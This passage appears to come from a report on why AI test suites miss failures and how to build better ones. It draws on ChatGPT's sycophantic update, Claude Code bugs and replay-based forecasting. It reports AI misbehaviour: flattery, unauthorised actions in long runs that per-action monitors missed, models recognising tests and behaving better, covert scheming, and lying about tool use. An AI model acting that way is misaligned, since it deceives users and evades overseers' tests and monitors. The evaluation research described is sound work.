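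Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", and asks what such tests would have shown. That depends on what the update was compared with. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also too sycophantic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. A regression test can miss a fault that grows a little with every update if it compares each version only with the one before, rather than with a fixed limit.

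OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes results from a sycophancy test that uses a fixed set of messages resembling real use that could provoke a bad response. The score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so the test gave a fair estimate of the change in production.

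OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes a good result on a similar test weaker evidence. The trials with real users are better evidence, provided their grader did not miss the same kinds of sycophancy as the one used in training. Outsiders cannot check this, because the card's sycophancy section gives the scores but not the messages or the scoring rule. They can only test the public model with their own prompts.

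### Mental health and emotional reliance

The next gap in OpenAI's tests involved worse harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations and listed long conversations among the things to improve.

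OpenAI already had baseline safety tests for suicide and self-harm when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. It said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to those tests for all future models.

Conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania or heightened emotional attachment are hard to find by random sampling. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. A random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Signs of heightened emotional attachment appear in about 0.03% of messages. OpenAI therefore deliberately chose more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that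 OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly.

The table compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. The last two columns show how much the share of bad responses fell on the test and, by OpenAI's estimate, in production.

| Area | August version passes | October version passes | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
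| Psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | About 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |

OpenAI warns that failure rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. The choice of cases may also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model handles a conversation badly half the time, and a tester includes that conversation because it went badly once. The same model will handle it well in half of later runs without having improved. This could help explain why the first two areas improved more on the test than in production. The suicide and self-harm test shows no such gap, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

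Clinicians found smaller improvements. They reviewed about 1,800 responses and judged that the October version gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. GPT-4o should have been easier to beat than the earlier GPT-5, which OpenAI had reported in August gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. The clinicians may have seen different conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so an automated grader has no clear standard to match.

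OpenAI soon used the new tests as regression tests, making both part of its safety review before releasing GPT-5.1. On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version but better than the August one. OpenAI published the result and released the model. It says most of the test cases are very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain bad behaviour by past models.

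Outsiders can see the scores but not the test cases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 results came with "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of the categories. Outsiders can more easily check the public model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

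### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's accounts concern product quality rather than safety, but a suite can miss an unsafe change for the same reasons it misses a drop in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes weeks of complaints from users of its programming agent to three separate causes.

One was an instruction, added on 16 April, that told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task required it. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each line did, and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two versions of Claude. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

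Anthropic does not name the test or give its size. A paired comparison could need about 690 cases to detect a drop of three percentage points, so the original tests may have been too small. They may instead have measured the wrong skills. The drop may also have been partly chance. If engineers run 20 tests and each has a 5% chance of showing a drop that isn't real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Both models did worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one line was easy, so Anthropic did not need strong proof that the drop was real.

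Another fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug caused the program to keep deleting it at every later turn. Claude forgot why it had started things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

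Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's post in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, had 11 of them open as he wrote and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. He may be unusual, but a developer can count idle sessions in its usage records instead of relying on an engineer's idea of normal use.

The remaining fault came from a decision Anthropic made on 4 March to reduce the amount of thinking Claude Code did by default, because long delays were making the program appear to freeze. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but it misjudged how much the worse results would matter. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

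Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It also tried its automated code reviewer on the changes that caused the idle-session bug. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a planted-fault test with a single fault, so it is weak evidence of how many other bugs the reviewer would find. The post does not mention a regression test for idle sessions. Outsiders can check the dates, the version numbers and the exact wording of the instruction, but they cannot rerun tests that Anthropic has not named.

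Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described three bugs in the systems that run the company's models. Anthropic's tests "simply didn't capture the degradation" that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests.

One of these bugs at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score on a suite of single-request cases would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The share of requests misrouted later reached 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

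Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous tests on its production systems. If those tests called the model directly, they would not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code, the program around the model. A suite therefore has to test the product as customers use it.

### Long-running models at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions during limited internal use. The existing release tests had not revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI suspended access to the model.

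The earlier tests did not match the length or conditions of real use. OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods, and many of its controls judged one action at a time. In a long run, each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, which a short test cannot reveal.

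OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in production, but gives no figures. OpenAI also recreated a small set of the earlier situations with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay.

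Outsiders can check almost none of this, because the model was internal and OpenAI published no counts. But the limited release let OpenAI discover the problem among its own staff, whereas the sycophantic update had gone to all ChatGPT users within two days.

### Would a larger suite have caught them?

| Case | Testing beforehand | Why the failure got through | Main additions | What outsiders can check |
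|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT sycophancy | Automated tests, user trial, expert testers | No sycophancy test; company overruled testers' doubts | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch | Scores, but not cases |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | Baseline tests for suicide and self-harm | No baseline tests for these areas | Two test sets for every new model | Scores, and the public model |
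| Claude server bugs, 2025 | Benchmarks, spot checks, release to a small group first | Noisy tests; few requests affected at first | More sensitive tests; tests in production | Dates and share of requests affected |
| Claude Code's default thinking | Tests of quality and delay | Company accepted a loss that the tests had shown | Broader tests and gradual release | The setting |
| Claude Code's idle sessions | Code review, automated tests, staff use | Fault needed an idle hour; experiments hid it | More staff use of the public version | Dates and version numbers |
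| Claude Code's word limits | Several weeks of tests | Tests too narrow, and perhaps too small | Broad suite for every change of instructions | The wording, but not the test |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Tests designed for shorter runs | Length and conditions unlike real use | Tests based on incidents; monitoring of whole runs | Almost nothing |

More cases of the same kind would not have helped in most of these incidents. Ten times as many mathematics questions would not have measured flattery, and a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update. A thousand short sessions cannot show a failure that appears only in sessions lasting all day. If no test session stays idle for an hour, the suite will miss the bug whether it has ten sessions or 10,000.

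The size of the test suite may have mattered in two cases. More runs through the production servers would have helped Anthropic notice a fault that affected a small share of requests. More cases in the original tests of the word limits might also have shown the drop, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell.

A reasonable objection is that the missing test is easy to name after a failure, but beforehand a developer has hundreds of candidates and cannot know which one will matter. The practical way to include the right one is to run many different tests. Anthropic's engineers did not need to predict which test would expose the word limits, because they ran a broad set and the score on one of them fell. This is a good argument for more kinds of test, but a much weaker one for a minimum number of cases.

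OpenAI had some idea of what to test for. It had a written rule against sycophancy, and it had researchers working on emotional reliance. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested an earlier model's answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in 2020 and found some of them disturbing. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

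Once a developer has the right kind of test, a larger suite becomes useful again. Twenty conversations about psychosis would have been enough to show that the October version of GPT-5 was much better than the August one, but probably not that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly worse.

OpenAI has since added tests that use conversations resembling real traffic, with users' identities removed. It used such tests before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 to estimate how often each model would produce disallowed content. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warned that traffic changes over time and that testers cannot fully recreate the settings in which people use a model, but said its earlier research had predicted whether failure rates would rise very sharply. Even with realistic conversations, a grader that looks for disallowed content would have passed most of the flattery in the sycophantic update.

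### The failures that nobody publishes

These seven cases show how suites fail but not how often, because developers seldom publish the failures their tests catch. Suppose one company's suite caught 95 failures last year and missed five, while another's caught none and missed five. The public might read about five incidents at each company and conclude the suites were equally poor.

The sample also over-represents companies that write about their mistakes, so a developer that publishes nothing may look better than Anthropic or OpenAI, however bad its tests are. Companies also choose how to explain their failures. OpenAI wrote that it had launched the sycophantic update because of "positive signals" from users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were also more likely to come back every day, but OpenAI's account does not mention this commercial benefit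 as a reason for the launch.

System cards contain some exceptions. The GPT-5 card reports that the main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI released the model, judged the sexual content to be of low severity, and promised improvements in both areas. By October, the pass rate had risen from the August version's 78.5% to 91.0% for sexually exploitative content, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% for threatening hate speech. GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content was a false alarm, because the test had counted translations of hateful text as failures even though OpenAI's rules allow them.

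All of these results concern models that OpenAI later released. To judge how well a suite works, outsiders would also need to know how many versions it stopped and why, and how many faults of the same kinds later appeared in production. Even those figures would need careful interpretation, since a company that submits worse versions for release testing will stop more of them.

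## Keeping a growing suite useful

Two years after launch, the retailer has had 48 incidents and written about 25 test cases for each, counting variants. Its suite has grown from 200 cases to 1,400, most of which concern failures that have already happened.

They also over-represent whatever people complain about. A customer who is wrongly refused $40 complains at once, but one who receives $45 instead of $40 rarely does. The retailer learned of the kettle incident only because a clerk happened to read the conversation. If most new cases come from complaints, the suite will contain many wrongful refusals and few overpayments, and developers who work to pass it will make the assistant more likely to pay. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar bias in tests for language models. Developers tend to build these tests around situations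 where a fault has occurred before, so the results may be a poor guide to how often it occurs elsewhere.

Cases also go out of date. Suppose the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60. The case of the 45-day-old kettle, in which the assistant must pay nothing, would then be wrong. If the case uses the live policy, it will block a version that correctly pays. If it contains a copy of the old policy, it will keep passing but test a rule that no longer exists.

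### What a growing suite costs

The yearly cost of running a suite is

cases × runs per case × price per run × releases per year

With ten runs per case, 20 cents per run and 50 releases a year, the original 200 cases cost $20,000 a year and the 1,400 cases cost $140,000.

False alarms also become more likely as the suite grows. With the 99.5% pass rate used earlier and a gate that allows each case one failure in ten runs, an unchanged assistant has an 80% chance of passing the gate with 200 cases and a 22% chance with 1,400.

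The usual remedy is to run different parts of the suite at different times. The retailer might divide its tests like this:

| Tests | When they run | Model runs each time | Times a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays of recorded tool requests | Every code change | None | 1,000 | Negligible |
| 40 grave cases, ten runs each | Every change to the model, instructions or tools | 400 | 250 | $20,000 |
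| All 1,400 cases: 30 runs for grave ones, three for the rest | Before each release | 5,280 | 50 | $52,800 |

This costs $72,800, about half as much as running every case ten times, and it tests the grave cases far more often. The saving comes from running each ordinary case only three times. That is too few runs to judge a case by itself, so the developers have to compare the old and new versions over groups of related cases.

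### Choosing tests for a particular change

If a developer edits only the payment tool, they can postpone the test cases that never use it. A new model or a new line in the instructions could affect any case, so developers need another way to guess which cases it broke.

*CASPER* proposes running a few cases from each slice, or group of related cases, and using the results to decide which slices to examine first. It starts with logs of the agent's old version running the whole suite. From each log, a program calculates ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of steps spent on testing. A search algorithm then sorts the cases into slices of 5 to 19 on which the old version behaved similarly and nearly always got the same result. After a change, developers run one to four cases from each slice on the new version. Statistical models use the changes in results and behaviour to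 rank the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them.

The researchers tried this on one application, a programming agent called mini-SWE-agent, with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They studied two model changes and two instruction changes. There were 52 or 60 slices, so running one case from each slice used 10–12% of the suite, and running four from each used 42–48%.

Each ranking's score was roughly the average share of worsened slices that developers would find as they worked down the list. With one case per slice, the method scored 0.47–0.54, compared with 0.40–0.45 for a random order. With four cases per slice, it scored 0.58–0.61. Across all settings, it improved on random order by 8% to 49%.

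Random order is a weak baseline because it ignores the new version's results, while *CASPER* first runs up to nearly half the suite. A fairer baseline would rank slices by how many of the sampled cases newly failed, which requires no behavioural measures. The researchers say they could find no existing method to compare with. They also reported only the best of 12 configurations for each change. On one change of model, the worst configuration scored 0.37, below the 0.41 for random order, and a team testing a new change would not know in advance which configuration to pick.

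The experiments give better evidence for the basic practice of checking results by group. Replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of tasks solved from 71.4% to 76.8%, yet results got worse in 7 of the 52 groups. Chance may explain some of these declines, since one extra failure was enough to count a group as worse.

A ranking by likelihood also ignores severity. A 2% chance that the system has started leaking addresses in one slice matters more than a 40% chance that it has become curt in another. The retailer could use this kind of ranking to choose among its ordinary cases, but it should run the severe ones regardless of where they rank.

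### Merging and retiring cases

Two test cases are probably duplicates if they have failed on the same past versions and the same planted faults. Cases that have always passed also have identical records, but they may test different things, so developers have to plant faults to tell them apart.

Merging duplicates usually loses little information. If the correlation between cases from one template is 0.5, ten of them carry about as much information as 1.8 independent cases, and two carry about as much as 1.3. Running two instead of ten would save the retailer 80% of the runs and lose about a quarter of the information. But Angell and colleagues found that wording sometimes matters enormously, so deleting the other eight wordings would be a mistake. The retailer can keep all ten and draw two at random before each release.

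Developers should remove a case when the thing it tests no longer exists, for example because the retailer no longer sells gift cards. If the policy has changed, they should correct the case instead. If a rule in the software now makes the failure impossible, they can rely mostly on a replay test and run the case fewer times with the real model.

A long record of passes is a weaker reason to retire a case. In the table above, a grave case costs about $800 a year to run. Suppose its failure has a 2% chance of returning each year and would cost $100,000 if nobody caught it before release. A test that nearly always catches it saves about $2,000 a year on average, though in most years it finds nothing. An ordinary case costs $30 a year. If its failure is just as likely to return but would cost only $500, the test saves about $10 a year, and the retailer could run it once a quarter instead, for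 $2.40 a year.

The past record also covers only versions the retailer has already tried. A case may have passed 100 times because one line in the instructions prevents the failure, and the next model may follow that line less reliably.

### When developers tune to the tests

A test suite's results become less informative as developers use it to improve the system. Each time a case fails, they adjust something until it passes, so after enough rounds a perfect score mainly reflects those repeated adjustments.

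The effect is strongest when failures become training data. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Fastino Labs that does this automatically for small models. The program sorts labelled production failures by type, then writes corrected examples and similar-looking inputs that need a different answer. It retrains the model on these, along with old training data so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. In tests on seven sets of artificial logs, this approach preserved or improved performance on all seven, while simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 percentage points.

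After such training, the model may pass the original failures only because it has memorised them. The program therefore also checks a held-out set of examples that the old model got right, and rejects the new model if it gets more than two of them wrong, a limit that would be too high for grave cases. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number over a percentage because a percentage would allow more regressions as the set grew.

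Scores on a held-out set also become too optimistic when the set is used to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on its cases or reads them. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of its instructions on 100 hidden cases, and every version truly passes 90% of runs. By luck, the best of them will score about 95% on average. If the retailer releases that version and reports its score, it will report a failure rate of about 5% when the true rate is 10%. It needs a second hidden set for the final measurement, which is the purpose of the fresh 1,000 inputs in Google's guidance.

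The retailer can keep its hidden variants useful for longer by moving a third of them into the ordinary suite each quarter and writing new ones. Because the cases change, a lower score than last quarter's may only mean that the new cases are harder. To check, the developers can run the previous version of the system on the new cases too.

The gap between the pass rates on open and hidden cases is worth tracking. Suppose the retailer randomly splits 400 cases into two equal sets, and the assistant later passes 198 of the open cases but only 184 of the hidden ones. If the cases are independent, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction less than once in 1,000 times. The developers have probably fitted the assistant to the open cases, so the hidden pass rate of 92% is a better estimate of how often it would pass new cases of the same sort.

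### When models recognise the tests

Hidden cases do not help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced tests of how well current models behave.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives an example. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model against one type of covert behaviour, then measured many types in 26 tests. The rate of covert behaviour fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers think this awareness probably explains part of the improvement.

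Stated awareness alone could explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall, even if every run in which the model mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in covert behaviour. However, the model may recognise many more tests than it mentions.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own runs and asked it whether each was a test or real use. It identified 98.9–100% of the tests, depending on the type, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. During the runs themselves, its reasoning had mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming but only 1.2% of tests for cheating on a task. A model that can spot a test when asked may not have noticed at the time, so these figures give only a range for the true rate of recognition.

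Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. In the retailer's suite, the clues might be a customer named Test User, an order numbered 12345, or a message that states every relevant fact in two tidy sentences. The retailer can mix its test cases with real conversations, ask a model to pick out the tests, and rewrite the ones the model finds.

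### Replaying fresh conversations

Real conversations lack most of these clues, and they include situations no developer thought to write down. Researchers at OpenAI have worked on what they call production evaluations since at least December 2025, and Williams and colleagues used the idea to forecast how a new model would behave after release.

The researchers take recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

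OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to include accurate and inaccurate ones. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
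| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, including the one for emotional reliance, which showed a slight fall, but the rate rose two and a half times.

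A developer could also forecast by assuming that rates will stay the same. Replaying conversations was more accurate than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate in 8. Developers most want to foresee these large changes, but they cannot know beforehand which categories will have them.

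Replay compares more favourably with OpenAI's curated tests, which were made from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For 13 large changes over three releases, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and the curated tests did so in seven. Three of the curated tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they found no failures in either the old model or the new one and so could not show a change. Without those three changes, replay was right on nine of ten and the curated tests on seven, which reduces replay's lead from five to two.

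Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved their method after the release and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but a team deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same software removed that source of error, and the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can improve the software but cannot control what users will ask next month.

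Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on things that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model use the live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 records of programming work by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to other services. When a model tried to tell a real run from its imitation, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without this help for the imitating model, the error rate was only 11.6%.

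Replays also need a grader that can judge a reply without a prepared answer. The retailer has no specific pass rule for a conversation nobody has read, so it must use general rules, such as never refunding more than the price. And replays miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Limits set by privacy

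OpenAI replayed only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used to improve its models, and it removed identifying details automatically. For the forecasts, it also left out temporary chats, business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models, and conversations with attached files. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive subjects, and the forecasts would not show whether a new model handled those badly.

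Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the real rates for recent models, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents. Public chats may therefore be useful for checking a chatbot, but they are a poor basis for testing a refund assistant that acts through tools.

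The retailer has its own records, but it needs its customers' permission or another legal basis to reuse them. It can delete the replays after grading and keep only the counts. If a replay fails, the retailer can rebuild the situation with an invented customer and add that to the fixed suite.

### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose the retailer can spend $1,200 on tests before each release, which buys 6,000 runs at 20 cents each. The division below is an illustration with invented figures, not a recommended standard.

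| Use | Runs | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old incidents: 40 grave cases run 30 times; five cases from each of 48 incidents run three times | 1,920 | $384 | Whether known failures have returned |
| Risk coverage: 200 cases across all listed risks and pairs of conditions, run five times | 1,000 | $200 | Whether the assistant handles risks that have not yet caused an incident |
| Fresh samples: 2,000 recent conversations, replayed once each | 2,000 | $400 | How often it fails in ordinary use |
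| Open-ended search by people and programs | 1,080 | $216 | New kinds of failure |

Old incidents make up about a third of the runs, whereas they would make up most of the runs if the retailer ran its whole suite. The retailer changes the five cases it runs for each incident from release to release, so it eventually runs all 25.

Fresh samples cannot replace the old incidents. The kettle failure occurred in 0.09% of refund conversations, so 2,000 replays would have a 17% chance of missing it even if all of them were refund conversations and timeouts occurred at their natural rate. Thirty runs with a forced timeout have less than a 1% chance of missing it. But if all 2,000 replays pass and the grader is reliable, they put an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate in conversations like these, which the incident cases cannot do however many times they are run.

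The right way to divide the budget changes with circumstances. Before launch there are no conversations to replay, so that third of the budget can go to risk coverage and open-ended search. When the retailer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, few old conversations will contain requests that use it, so search should again get a larger share. If the search finds no new kinds of failure over several releases, the retailer should try different testers before cutting the search budget, since the old ones may have run out of ideas.

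The table leaves out people's time, which may cost more than the runs. If a grader flags 2% of the 2,000 replays and a clerk spends three minutes on each flagged conversation, reviewing all 40 takes two hours. To learn what the grader misses, the retailer also needs someone to read conversations it passed, and reading 40 of those takes another two hours.
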